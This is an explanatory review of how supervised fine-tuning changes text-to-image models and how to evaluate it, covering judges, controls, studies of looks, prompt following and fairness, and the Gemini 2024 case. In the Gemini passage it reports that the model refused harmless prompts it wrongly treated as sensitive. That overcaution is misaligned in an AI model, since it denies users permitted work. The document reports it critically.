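Test results can be misleading when a developer evaluates a model with the same preference score used to select its training images, or with a score that has similar biases. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) describes training models to fill in missing parts of pictures, using HPS version 2 to choose the training examples. With one base model, the result ranked first or second in nine of 12 evaluations by public preference models, and GPT-4's ratings were broadly consistent with this. With another, it ranked that high in only four, and GPT-4 rated a model trained with PickScore clearly higher. The paper attributes this to biases that HPS version 2 and many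 other scores may share. A developer can reduce this risk by testing with people, or at least with a score not used to choose the data.

### Vision-language models as judges

A general vision-language model can judge an image against written instructions, for example by rating composition from 1 to 5 or checking a list of requirements. It is more flexible than a detector because the developer can describe almost any goal, but the model can recognize only some of the properties a developer might ask about.

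*ImagenWorld* (2026) compares such a judge with people on several criteria. For relevance to the prompt, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's, about as high as between two people. For visible defects, the judge agreed with people less than they agreed with one another, and it was too lenient about unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports an overall correlation of 0.87 but weaker agreement when the task depended on text inside the image. Such a judge can therefore be adequate for testing prompt following but not the fidelity goals that several developers state.

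Simple agreement rates can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose people pass 80 per cent of images, and a judge also passes 80 per cent but picks them at random. The two will agree on 68 per cent of images by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge agrees with people on 92 per cent of images, its kappa is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. *KnowVis* (2026) reports 91 to 92 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.71 to 0.75 from rerunning its judge or replacing it with others. *MDMR-Bench* reports 85 per cent agreement and a kappa of 0.64 for its default judge.

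The choice of judge can matter a lot. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) tests four models as judges on 2,400 outputs that experts had labelled. Their agreement with the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.81, and the project adopted the model with the highest score. This shows only that the judge works for that task, so a developer with a different goal needs its own labels.

Judges can also miss the same mistakes as other models. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares training a generator by reinforcement learning to having a vision-language model pick the best of 16 images from the base model. Three vision-language judges, including one from a different model family, passed far more of the wrong images chosen by the picker than of those from the trained model, so all three reported a smaller gap between the methods than people did. The same could happen in SFT when one vision-language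 model filters the training images and another tests the result, because the filter will have kept the kinds of mistake that both miss.

### Goals about many images

Diversity and fair representation are properties of a set of images, so a test has to generate many images from the same prompt. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) notes that most generators produce very different images each time they run the same prompt.

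A common measure of diversity converts the images generated from one prompt into features and averages the distance between every pair. If the average distance between twenty images of a kitchen falls after fine-tuning, the kitchens have become more alike. But a model that draws a warped cupboard in a different place each time could also score well, so this measure is useful only alongside a measure of quality. *EvalGIM* (2024), a software library for testing generators, plots realism, diversity and consistency with the prompt together to show when improving one worsens another. It also compares performance across groups, which can reveal that a model draws some kinds of people or places less well.

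Testing representation also requires a reference distribution, and there are several possible ones for AWS's "basketball players" prompt. Suppose a developer generates many single portraits for "a basketball player", and the share showing men falls from 70 per cent before fine-tuning to 55 per cent after.

| Reference share of men | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 5 points |
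| 75% | 5 points | 20 points |

Fine-tuning moves the model closer to equal numbers of men and women and further from a reference of 75 per cent men. A developer should state its reference before seeing the results, because almost any change can look like progress if it chooses the reference afterwards.

The sample also has to be large enough. If 60 of 100 portraits show men, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. With 1,000 portraits, the range narrows to about 57 to 63 per cent. A picture of a five-player team contains less information than five separate portraits. If the model draws only all-male or all-female teams, 100 team pictures provide 100 observations, not 500. A person or classifier also has to label the people in the pictures, and can judge only how they appear.

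Automatic scores can be biased toward some groups of people. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) describes a way to check for this, using pictures of a person baking and varying the person's gender and ethnicity in the prompt. If a preference model consistently gives higher scores to pictures of one group, a developer who uses it to choose training images could accidentally shift representation.

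### Isolating the effect of fine-tuning

To isolate the effect of SFT, the developer has to compare the model immediately before and after that stage, with the same prompts, image size, number of denoising steps and guidance strength. The prompts must be new to both versions, and the developer should not have used them to choose a checkpoint. Even an accurate test of two products doesn't show that fine-tuning caused a difference between them, because a new release may also have a different base model, a better prompt rewriter or stricter filters.

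Using the same seeds gives both models the same starting noise, which removes some of the luck from each comparison if their pictures still have similar layouts. Using several seeds per prompt reduces the luck further. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates the random error in a model's benchmark score at about 1.3 points for a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 2.4 points for one of FLUX.2, with one image per prompt. Averaging four images per prompt roughly halved both figures. At 2.4 points per model, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a three-point gain could easily be due to chance.

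The base and fine-tuned models must also get the same number of attempts. *GenAI-Bench* reports that using VQAScore to pick the best of nine images significantly raises human ratings without any training. If the developer shows an image picked from several by the fine-tuned model and the first image from the base model, some of the apparent gain comes from selection.

Filters should be off when a fine-tuned model is compared with its base model, because they remove the images on which the two differ most. Suppose the base model produces 20 unsafe images out of 100 and the filter catches 18, leaving two unsafe images among the 82 that users receive, or 2.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, the model produces ten unsafe images and the filter catches nine, leaving one among 91, or 1.1 per cent. Fine-tuning halved the share of unsafe images the model produces, from 20 per cent to 10, but with the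 filter on, the measured drop is only about 1.3 percentage points. Filters should still be on when the finished service is tested.

A before-and-after comparison also needs a control. Fine-tuning adds training and often new captions or a higher resolution, and any of these could improve the model even if the developer's careful choice of images did not. The control is a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps on an equally large set of ordinary images with captions from the same source.

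| Model | Images that meet the goal |
|---|---|
| Base model | 60% |
| Control, fine-tuned on ordinary images | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on chosen images | 72% |

In this invented example, SFT improved the result by 12 points, but only 6 of them came from the choice of images. Without the control, the developer would attribute all 12 to that choice and might spend far more on annotators than the gain justifies.

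If the ordinary images used as a control are a random sample from the web, the chosen set may differ from them in subject as well as quality. Matching the sets by subject, for example with equal numbers of kitchens, portraits and beaches, gives a better estimate of the effect of quality alone. The learning rate also has to suit both sets.

Outsiders can run this comparison only if the developer releases the weights from before SFT.

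## How much does fine-tuning improve looks and prompt following?

Dai and colleagues compared Emu's images from before and after SFT. People strongly preferred the fine-tuned model's images for their looks and, by a smaller margin, for how well they followed the prompts. Later studies mostly agree about looks but disagree about prompt following.

### Emu against its own base model

Emu's base model had 2.8 billion trainable weights in its main network and was trained on 1.1 billion captioned images. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned it for at most 15,000 steps, which used each of the 2,000 pictures 480 times. The loss was still falling when they stopped, but longer training would have narrowed the range of things the model could draw.

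They tested both versions on 1,600 PartiPrompts, a standard public set, and on 2,100 prompts based on what people ask image generators for. Language models had rephrased the second set to sound like ordinary users. Five people compared each pair of images for visual appeal without seeing the prompt. Three people compared each pair for prompt following; they saw the prompt and were told to ignore how attractive the images were.

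| Goal | Prompts | Fine-tuned model wins | Base model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual appeal | PartiPrompts | 82.9% | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| Visual appeal | User-style | 91.2% | 7.9% | 0.9% |
| Prompt following | PartiPrompts | 36.7% | 21.0% | 42.3% |
| Prompt following | User-style | 47.9% | 18.5% | 33.6% |

The win rates for prompt following look low because raters often found that both images matched the prompt, or that neither did. Excluding these ties, the fine-tuned model won 64 per cent of the time on PartiPrompts and 72 per cent on the user-style prompts. The base model's image matched the prompt better in about one in five of all comparisons. Some of those losses are due to chance, since two images from the same model can also differ in how well they match the prompt.

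The preference for the fine-tuned model was large, but the figures for visual appeal may overstate it. If the team took a majority vote of the five raters, and each rater had the same chance of choosing the fine-tuned model on every prompt, a win rate of 83 per cent would mean that a single rater chose it about 70 per cent of the time, and a win rate of 91 per cent would mean about 77 per cent.

Although Emu's annotators had followed rules from professional photography, people also preferred the fine-tuned model's sketches and cartoons. Dai and colleagues then built a model that removes noise directly from pixels and another that fills in missing image tokens. After fine-tuning on 2,000 images, both produced more appealing images and followed prompts better.

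However, these comparisons did not include a control model fine-tuned on ordinary pictures. SFT also used hand-written captions and a different noise setting, so the results show the effect of the whole stage but not how much of it came from the choice of images.

### The first 100 images

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the model on random samples of different sizes from their image set to find out how many images it needed. They compared each version's visual appeal with that of SDXL, one of the best public models at the time.

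| Fine-tuning images | Wins against SDXL | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 1.4% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 1.5% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 1.9% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 2.6% | 30.4% |

The first 100 images produced about 84 per cent of the total gain. Dai and colleagues believe SFT moves the model toward a kind of picture that it could already draw. That would fit this result, because 100 pictures seem too few to teach the model to draw everything in the test prompts.

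The remaining 1,900 images added 6.7 points. If the test used all 1,600 PartiPrompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The 6.7-point gain is then unlikely to be chance, but the 2.9-point gain from 100 to 1,000 images is less certain.

In its main comparison with SDXL, Emu won 68 per cent of the time on PartiPrompts and 71 per cent on the user-style prompts. The row for the untuned model matters most for judging SFT, because that model had the same architecture and pre-training as Emu but lost to SDXL about three times out of four. Better architecture or pre-training data alone therefore can't explain Emu's wins.

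### Alchemist on five models

In a broader 2025 test, Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on Alchemist's 3,350 images and compared each with its original release. They also fine-tuned a control copy of each version on 3,350 images from LAION-Aesthetics v2, a public collection of images that a model predicted to be attractive. Three trained raters judged each pair of images on appeal, complexity (how detailed the scene is), prompt following and fidelity, and the majority decided.

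The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the Alchemist version won. The first four columns of figures are against the original release, and the last is against the control.

| Model | Appeal | Complexity | Prompt following | Fidelity | Appeal against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64 | 78 | 53 | 47 | 60 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 69 | 81 | 57 | 56 | 56 |
| SDXL | 61 | 78 | 52 | 51 | 58 |
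| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 57 | 67 | 51 | 50 | 58 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 62 | 72 | 49 | 41 | 57 |

The test used 500 prompts. If there are no ties, a win rate of about 55 per cent or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The win rates for appeal and complexity pass that threshold for every model. Complexity rose most, which makes sense because the team had sought detailed images for the fine-tuning set. But added complexity doesn't help a user who wants a plain white mug on a plain table.

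The control, which was fine-tuned on LAION images, helps separate the effect of the choice of images from the effect of extra training. The Alchemist version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium beat the control on looks by about as much as it beat the original release, so fine-tuning on LAION images probably did little for the model's looks. The Alchemist version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 beat the control by much less than it beat the original, so LAION images probably provided part of the gain. The two sets may also have differed in their captions, since Alchemist's imitated users' prompts.

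Prompt following hardly changed, with the possible exception of Stable Diffusion 2.1. This is partly because Startsev and colleagues, where possible, chose the checkpoint with the best appeal and complexity among those with no significant decline on the other criteria, including prompt following. The result therefore shows that a developer can improve looks without losing prompt following, but not that fine-tuning has no effect on it.

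Fine-tuning took little compute, with 12 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor) for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 576 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. According to the team, the fine-tuned SDXL and 3.5 Medium came close on appeal and complexity to FLUX.1-dev, a model about four times their size.

### Lower fidelity in the largest model

Fine-tuning made Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large worse on fidelity. Raters preferred the fine-tuned version on this measure in only 41 per cent of comparisons, and in 40 per cent when the team repeated the test with two non-square image shapes.

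Startsev and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a richer scene has more places for a defect to appear. The second is that the developers of newer models may already have fine-tuned them after pre-training, and further fine-tuning on Alchemist could interfere with the earlier fine-tuning.

Greater complexity can't be the whole reason, because Stable Diffusion 2.1 gained the most complexity of the five models and its fidelity improved. The control gives some support to the second explanation. The Alchemist version of 3.5 Large won 55 per cent of fidelity comparisons against the LAION version, although raters found the Alchemist images more complex 76 per cent of the time. So the LAION version probably lost at least as much fidelity, without the added complexity to explain it. This suggests that further fine-tuning harmed the model whichever images the team used. But 3.5 Medium,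 from the same generation, stayed at 50 per cent, so the explanation may depend on details of each model's training that outsiders don't know.

### People and Fréchet distance disagree about SDXL

People preferred SDXL's pictures after fine-tuning, even though its Fréchet distance worsened from 73.4 to 97.4. Fréchet distance measures how much the pictures differ from a reference set, here MJHQ-30K, and that set may not match what raters find attractive.

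The distance fell for the other four models. SDXL had started closer to the reference than any of them, so a change of style was most likely to increase its distance. The distance rose even more for the control version of SDXL, to 108.9. Dai and colleagues had left this kind of score out of their results because it agrees poorly with human judgement.

### Do more images help?

Emu improved as its fine-tuning set grew from 100 to 2,000 images. Startsev and colleagues found the opposite when they enlarged Alchemist from 3,350 images to about 7,000 and 19,000. In comparisons of visual appeal, the version fine-tuned on the original set beat the 7,000-image version 61 or 62 per cent of the time for four of the five models. It beat the 19,000-image version 60 to 75 per cent of the time for all five. The team searched again for good training settings for the larger sets, but found none that made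 them match the original.

Dai and colleagues drew their smaller sets at random from the same 2,000 pictures, so the number of pictures changed while their average quality stayed about the same. Startsev and colleagues instead made their larger sets by lowering the score an image needed for selection, so every added image scored lower than those already in the set.

As an invented example, suppose the best 3,350 images average 9 out of 10 for quality, the next 3,650 average 8, and the next 12,000 average 7.

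| Images in the set | Average quality |
|---|---|
| 3,350 | 9.0 |
| 7,000 | 8.5 |
| 19,000 | 7.5 |

The largest of these sets would give the model the least attractive images, on average, to learn from. A random half of the 3,350 images would still have an average score of 9, but it would cover fewer subjects and styles. That could explain why Emu improved slightly with more images of the same quality.

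More images of the same quality don't always help, though. Startsev and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on about 31,000 LAION images, to check whether the control set had lost because it was small. The smaller control set was a random sample of LAION images that met the same image-size requirement, so the two sets should have had similar quality. The larger set did no better, and for four of the five models, Alchemist's lead on appeal was wider against it than against the smaller set. One possible reason is that a few thousand images were already enough to move the models to LAION's level, and the rest added nothing new.

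There are also exceptions where the larger set did about as well as the smaller one, or better. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the 3,350-image and 7,000-image versions were almost equal on appeal, at 52 per cent to 48, and the larger set had a slight edge on complexity. For the two oldest models, the larger sets won 54 to 57 per cent of comparisons on prompt following. A developer who cares most about prompt following might therefore choose a larger set than one who cares most about looks.

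Startsev and colleagues conclude that 3,350 images is the best size, but they report comparisons only with larger sets. To separate the effect of size from that of quality, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on a random 1,000 of Alchemist's images and another on its 1,000 highest-scoring images.

### Human labels for prompt following

Lee and colleagues aimed at prompt following from the start. In 2023 they used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 27,528 images from 2,700 simple prompts, such as "two green dogs on the table". People labelled the images as follows, skipping any they couldn't judge:

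| Type of prompt | Images | Good | Bad | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 6,480 | 34.4% | 61.0% | 4.6% |
| Colour | 3,480 | 70.4% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Background | 2,400 | 66.9% | 33.1% | 0.0% |
| Combinations | 15,168 | 35.8% | 59.9% | 4.3% |

The model got colours and backgrounds right about twice as often as numbers, so counting had the most room to improve.

To get more out of each label, the team gave its reward model a second exercise besides predicting these judgements. For an image labelled good, a program wrote several false prompts, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and the reward model had to pick out the true one. The probability it gives to each prompt is

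probability = e^(score / T) / sum of e^(score / T) over all the prompts

where T is a setting that controls how sharply the scores separate. If the scores are 0.9 for "red dog" and 0.3 for each false prompt, and T is 0.2, the true prompt gets a probability of about 91 per cent. This exercise made the reward model more accurate on objects and prompts it had not seen.

Lee and colleagues then used reward-weighted training, which falls between ordinary SFT and preference training because the generator still learns to imitate example images (here its own), but the reward model's scores determine how much each image counts. Training on a picture of exactly four dogs can make the generator draw four dogs more often, but only if it sometimes drew four dogs before.

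In the final test, nine people compared the fine-tuned model with the original on each of 120 prompts. Half of the prompts named objects that were not in the labelled set, such as tigers. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine raters said the fine-tuned model matched the prompt better. The team reports an improvement of up to 47 per cent.

The method slightly reduced fidelity. The team warns that a naive version can reduce it much more, even while prompt following improves. To limit this, the team relied mainly on the second term of the loss function, which kept training the model on other images. These were 625,000 LAION images that a model had rated as attractive, so the term may have done more than preserve the fine-tuned model's earlier behavior.

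Lee and colleagues also improved prompt following without changing the generator, by producing several images and using the reward model to choose among them. The developer has to pay for the extra images on every request, whereas fine-tuning is a one-time expense. But choosing among several images is a useful baseline, because fine-tuning is worth its risk to fidelity only if it works better.

### A before-and-after test at Apple

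Chen and colleagues published results for each training stage of DiT-Air/XXL, Apple's six-billion-parameter model, including the checkpoints just before and after SFT. They fine-tuned on only 1,033 images for 2,500 steps with a batch size of 64, so the model processed each image about 155 times. They first filtered the images using two models that predict attractiveness. People then chose a varied set from the remaining images and wrote precise captions in the style of the team's captioning model.

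| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| T2I-CompBench, a test of prompts that combine objects and attributes | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| CLIPScore | 33.5 | 34.2 |
| PickScore | 20.7 | 21.5 |
| LAION aesthetic score | 5.62 | 5.89 |
| Fréchet distance (lower is better) | 13.0 | 22.5 |

The 4.8-point gain on GenEval is unlikely to be due to lucky starting noise, because the team generated 64 images per prompt instead of the usual four. The gain was also larger than that of the previous training stage, in which the model learned to draw at a higher resolution. That stage raised GenEval by 3.1 points using more than 200 million images, counting repeats, while SFT used 160,000.

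The higher aesthetic score is weaker evidence, because the team used LAION's aesthetic model to filter the fine-tuning images and a LAION aesthetic model to score the results. The team didn't use GenEval to choose the images, so the higher GenEval score doesn't have this problem. But GenEval relies on an object detector, and objects may simply be easier to detect in clearer, better-lit pictures.

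As with SDXL, the Fréchet distance got worse while most other scores improved. Chen and colleagues attribute the worse distance to the shift in style and consider the measure less reliable after fine-tuning.

### Drawing text

Developers now use SFT to improve more than looks. According to Wu and colleagues, recent pipelines first refine the model on 10 to 50 million images with new captions, so that it follows instructions better and attaches each attribute to the right object. They then use 100,000 to a million images chosen by experts to teach specialised skills, such as drawing text in two languages, keeping a person's identity the same in different poses and getting perspective right. *Wan-Image* also gives attractiveness and precise instruction following as the two aims of its SFT stage.

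Statements of these aims are easier to find than measurements of how much SFT helps achieve them. *SeFi-Image* reports detailed text scores for models that went through SFT, but its ablation (a comparison with one part of the training removed) isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed. Reinforcement learning raised the share of words the largest model drew correctly from 87.8 to 89.5 per cent on CVTG-2K, a test of text in images. The 87.8 per cent reflects all the training up to the end of SFT, including pre-training on 28 million synthetic text images.

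The three sizes of SeFi-Image show how much depends on the model that a developer fine-tunes. All three went through the same training stages with the same data. These are their scores before any reinforcement learning:

| Model size | GenEval | Words correct on CVTG-2K | LongTextBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.87 | 71.8% | 0.855 |
| 2 billion weights | 0.87 | 77.3% | 0.847 |
| 5 billion weights | 0.87 | 87.8% | 0.967 |

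The models perform equally on GenEval's simple prompts, but the largest is far ahead on text. It also had a larger text encoder, so its lead may not be due only to the number of weights in the generator. Fine-tuning on a good dataset didn't bring the smaller models up to its level on text.

### Teaching a model to plan first

*ReasonGen-R1* (2025) isolates the effect of SFT, but with a different kind of training example. It uses SFT to teach Janus-Pro-7B, a model that builds images from tokens, to write out its reasoning before generating an image, and then applies reinforcement learning. The complete system scored 18 per cent higher than a version trained without SFT.

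This comparison favours SFT somewhat. The version without SFT couldn't switch from writing to drawing by itself, so the researchers told it to write its reasoning and then inserted the signal that starts an image. Some of the 18 per cent may therefore come from learning the format of the task.

SFT alone was not enough either. The written reasoning came from a GPT model, and the researchers note that such reasoning doesn't always lead to the best pictures. The image model can learn to imitate a plan for "two red cups left of a blue plate" without learning which plans help it draw two cups.

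### Why the results differ

Caption quality could explain much of the disagreement about prompt following. Prompt following improved in Emu and DiT-Air, which used captions written by people, but hardly changed in Alchemist, which used captions written by a model.

But captions can't be the only cause. Models fine-tuned on a rival set, which Startsev and colleagues built with public quality models, followed prompts far worse than those fine-tuned on Alchemist. The team presumably captioned both sets in the same way, so the choice of pictures can also affect prompt following. A model can also improve when its pre-training captions weren't mostly poor. Apple's model did, and a captioning model had written nine tenths of its pre-training captions.

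A base model that knows more can produce better pictures after SFT, and Dai and colleagues report that a stronger base gives a better final result. They also warn that SFT doesn't fill gaps in the base model's knowledge, so the tuned model may still struggle with objects it didn't learn properly in pre-training. However, a model whose ordinary output is already good has less room to improve. Emu's base model had broad knowledge but its default images were unattractive, so it was close to the ideal starting point for a large gain.

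Earlier tuning may be the most important difference. The Emu and DiT-Air experiments measured the first SFT that each model received. Startsev and colleagues started from public releases, some of which had probably been through similar tuning already, which would make Alchemist their second round. The win rate for prompt following was 53 and 57 per cent for the two oldest models and 51 and 49 per cent for the two newest. These differences are small enough to be partly chance, but they fit the idea that most of the easy improvement comes from the first round.

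A company that fine-tunes its own newly pre-trained model can therefore reasonably hope for results like Emu's. Someone who downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it again should expect a smaller improvement in looks, little change in prompt following, and possibly more defects.

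## Can fine-tuning make outputs safer and more representative?

Fine-tuning can change who appears in a model's pictures, sometimes by a lot, but it is less effective at keeping content out of them. SFT suits both goals less well than it suits changing how pictures look. Examples can't show a model what to leave out. Representation is difficult for a different reason. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes fairness as "a property of the output distribution", but the denoising loss scores each training image separately and doesn't compare the pictures a model makes for the same prompt. Developers can still influence representation through the mix of pictures in the training set.

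### From 90/10 to 50/50

Suppose a base model draws a man 90 per cent of the time when given the prompt "a senator". The developer fine-tunes it on pictures of senators, half of them men and half women, all captioned "a senator". The loss for that caption is lowest when the model draws men and women equally often. The share of men should therefore fall toward 50 per cent, though it might be 70 per cent if the developer stops training halfway.

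The fine-tuning set has no examples of "a male senator" or "a US senator in 1850", when every US senator was a man. The effect of fine-tuning on those prompts depends on how far the network treats them like "a senator". The table shows the share of men in two extreme cases.

| Prompt | Share of men wanted | Before | After, if only "a senator" changes | After, if the change spreads fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
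| "a senator" | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| "a male senator" | 100% | 99% | 99% | 50% |
| "a US senator in 1850" | 100% | 97% | 97% | 50% |

Real results should fall between the two. The developer wants the balancing to spread to some other prompts, such as "a senator giving a speech". To stop it spreading too far, the training set needs pictures captioned "a male senator" that all show men, and historical pictures with the historical mix of people. That works for the exceptions the developer thinks of, but the outcome for others depends on how well the network generalises from the examples it has.

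### Balanced synthetic pictures

Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, tried this approach at Runway, a company that makes image and video generators. They generated a balanced set of images instead of collecting one. They used a template to combine 57 ethnicities and 170 professions with genders, age groups, clothing and places, then used GPT-3.5 to add detail to the resulting prompts. SDXL then generated about 89,000 images, with men and women in roughly equal numbers. Only 596 prompts specified a non-binary person.

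The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL itself on these pictures, once with captions that named the person's ethnicity and gender and once with captions that didn't. It then tested each model on 340 prompts that named neither, generating ten images per prompt, and divided the share of women in the images by the share of men. Under a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 indicates bias against women.

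| Model | Women | Men | Ratio | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, original | 31% | 69% | 0.45 | 18% |
| Fine-tuned, captions name the group | 47% | 53% | 0.89 | 32% |
| Fine-tuned, captions don't | 61% | 39% | 1.57 | 18% |
| SDXL, original | 32% | 68% | 0.46 | 8% |
| Fine-tuned, captions name the group | 31% | 69% | 0.45 | 14% |
| Fine-tuned, captions don't | 38% | 62% | 0.61 | 12% |

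Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed far more than SDXL. The ratio of women to men, 1.57, passes the 0.8 rule only because the rule is applied in one direction. The ratio of men to women is 0.64, which fails.

Fine-tuning on captions that omit a person's demographic group should affect neutral prompts more than fine-tuning on captions that name it, as with any quality that captions leave unnamed. SDXL's gender balance followed this pattern. Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed a lot with either kind of caption, and Esposito and colleagues leave the reason to future research.

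A further experiment showed that the skin tones a model draws can closely follow the mix in its training pictures. After training on 11,900 pictures of people with dark skin, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew dark skin 81 per cent of the time. After training on 35,600 pictures split equally among light, medium and dark skin, it drew light skin 39 per cent of the time, medium 26 per cent and dark 34 per cent.

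The skin-tone figures are rough, however. A vision-language model, BLIP-2, classified both the training pictures and the results. On 750 images that the team labelled by hand, it classified gender correctly 99.9 per cent of the time but skin tone only 63.4 per cent. After training on medium-toned pictures alone, 66 per cent of outputs were still classified as "light", which may reflect BLIP-2's errors as much as the generator's actual output.

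In 64 per cent of comparisons, people also preferred the faces from the version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on captions without group names. Its training pictures came from SDXL, a stronger model, so the preference probably has little to do with balance. Every test prompt was neutral, so the experiment can't show whether "a male senator" still produced a man.

### Training toward a chosen distribution

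Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, put the distribution into the loss itself. Their method works on batches of pictures that the model has just drawn:

1. The model draws a batch for one prompt, such as 24 portraits of "a geologist".
2. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to be a man's or a woman's.
3. The program draws a random set of target labels from the distribution the developer has chosen, and assigns them to the pictures so that the total change is as small as possible. Averaging over many such draws gives each picture a target and a degree of confidence in it.
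4. Where the confidence is high enough, the loss pushes the picture toward its target.
5. Other terms in the loss keep each picture close to what the original model would have drawn from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic.

If the classifier rates four portraits as 95, 90, 80 and 60 per cent likely to be men, and the goal is equal numbers of men and women, the last portrait needs the least change to count as a woman. It gets the target "woman" unless all four random labels are "man", which happens one time in 16, so the confidence in that target is 94 per cent. The first portrait gets "man" with the same confidence. The targets for the middle two reach only 69 per cent, below the threshold of 80 that Shen and colleagues used for gender, so this part of the loss excludes them. Training therefore moves only the last portrait toward a woman's face, which makes the model slightly more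 balanced for the next batch.

Shen and colleagues call this supervised fine-tuning, but the model has no finished pictures to imitate, so the method is closer to reward-based training. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations, using LoRA on the text encoder, and tested it on 50 other occupations. Their bias score is the average difference between the groups' shares of the images, so a 90/10 split scores 0.8 and an even split scores zero.

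| Training target | Gender bias | Race bias | Older people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.67 | 0.42 | 20% |
| Even gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | Not reported |
| Even race | 0.74 | 0.12 | Not reported |
| Even gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 15% |
| Even gender and race, 25% older people | 0.15 | 0.09 | 25% |

These are large improvements. Even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 on gender bias by chance, given the 60 images per prompt that the team used. Adding a sentence about fairness to the prompt, without any training, reduced gender bias only to 0.56.

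Attributes without a target did not improve. Training for race alone made gender balance slightly worse, and training for gender and race made older people rarer until the team added a target for age. The age target also shows that the method can aim for an uneven split. Someone still has to choose the split, and AWS's "basketball players" prompt leaves open what it should be.

Training used one template, "a photo of the face of a ...", and the effect carried over only partly to other kinds of prompt. On 40 freely worded captions about people at work, race bias fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. A prompt for a painting of a "woman" correctly still produced women. More of them were Asian than before, but there was no similar increase in Black or Indian women. This check on general prompts covered 19 examples, which the lead author judged by eye, and did not systematically test historical settings.

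A balanced default also may not last. *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025) examined a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 whose weights researchers had edited to balance gender in six professions. Later fine-tuning weakened the effect in all six. A customer who fine-tunes a model on pictures of its own products could therefore undo some of the developer's work without meaning to.

More recent methods use explicit rewards. *HoloFair* (2026) gives an image a higher reward when its group is scarcer among the images for the same prompt. If a prompt produces nine images of men and one of a woman, the woman's image gets a reward of log(9/1), or about 2.2, and each man's gets −2.2. With five of each, every image gets zero. The formula's target is an even split, so a developer who wanted accurate images of the all-male 1850 Senate would have to turn it off for that prompt.

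### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app applied a diversity goal to the wrong prompts. Google gave the app the ability to generate pictures of people in early February 2024 and had paused the feature by 22 February, after complaints about the race of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) describes these complaints. The best-known examples were images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers.

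The next day, Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexual images and depictions of real people. Google had also wanted the feature to work for users everywhere, so a request for football players or someone walking a dog should return a range of people. But a request for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should return what the user asked for.

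Raghavan said the tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model also became much more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Raghavan didn't say what kind of tuning this was. He named the generator, Imagen 2, but "tuned" could mean that Google changed the generator's weights, trained or instructed the language model that sends it prompts, or adjusted a filter. The refusals probably didn't come from the generator, since a diffusion model draws something for any prompt. The misplaced variety could have come from either the generator or the prompts.

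Asking for diversity in a prompt can make pictures of historical events less accurate, even when the model's weights are unchanged. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) used 756 fact-checked cases and added phrases such as "from diverse racial groups" to requests for pictures of people in historical events. An automatic classifier checked which of seven racial groups were present in each picture from DALL-E 3. The picture was right about a group if it matched the historical record on whether that group took part. DALL-E 3 was right 65 per cent of the time without the added phrase and about 56 or 57 per cent of the time with it. Accuracy rose to 69 per cent when a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added the facts to the prompt.

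The Gemini case is therefore poor evidence for or against SFT, but better evidence about how to state a goal. Google meant something closer to "show a range of people when neither the prompt nor its setting determines who they are" than simply "show a range of people". Annotators need the longer version to know which pictures to choose for a historical caption, and testers need it to know that they should try "a Black teacher" and "a German soldier in 1943" as well as "a teacher". A developer who tests only neutral prompts, as Esposito and colleagues did, would record the faulty Gemini as a success.

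The exceptions can be hard to define, even for history. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell to generate 30,000 pictures from prompts such as "a person listening to music in the 17th century". They report that the models failed to reflect plausible demographics for each period. But they judged plausibility against a language model's estimates, and the prompts don't name a country. If the person could be anywhere in the world, most of the people pictured should probably be Asian, since most people lived in Asia at the time.

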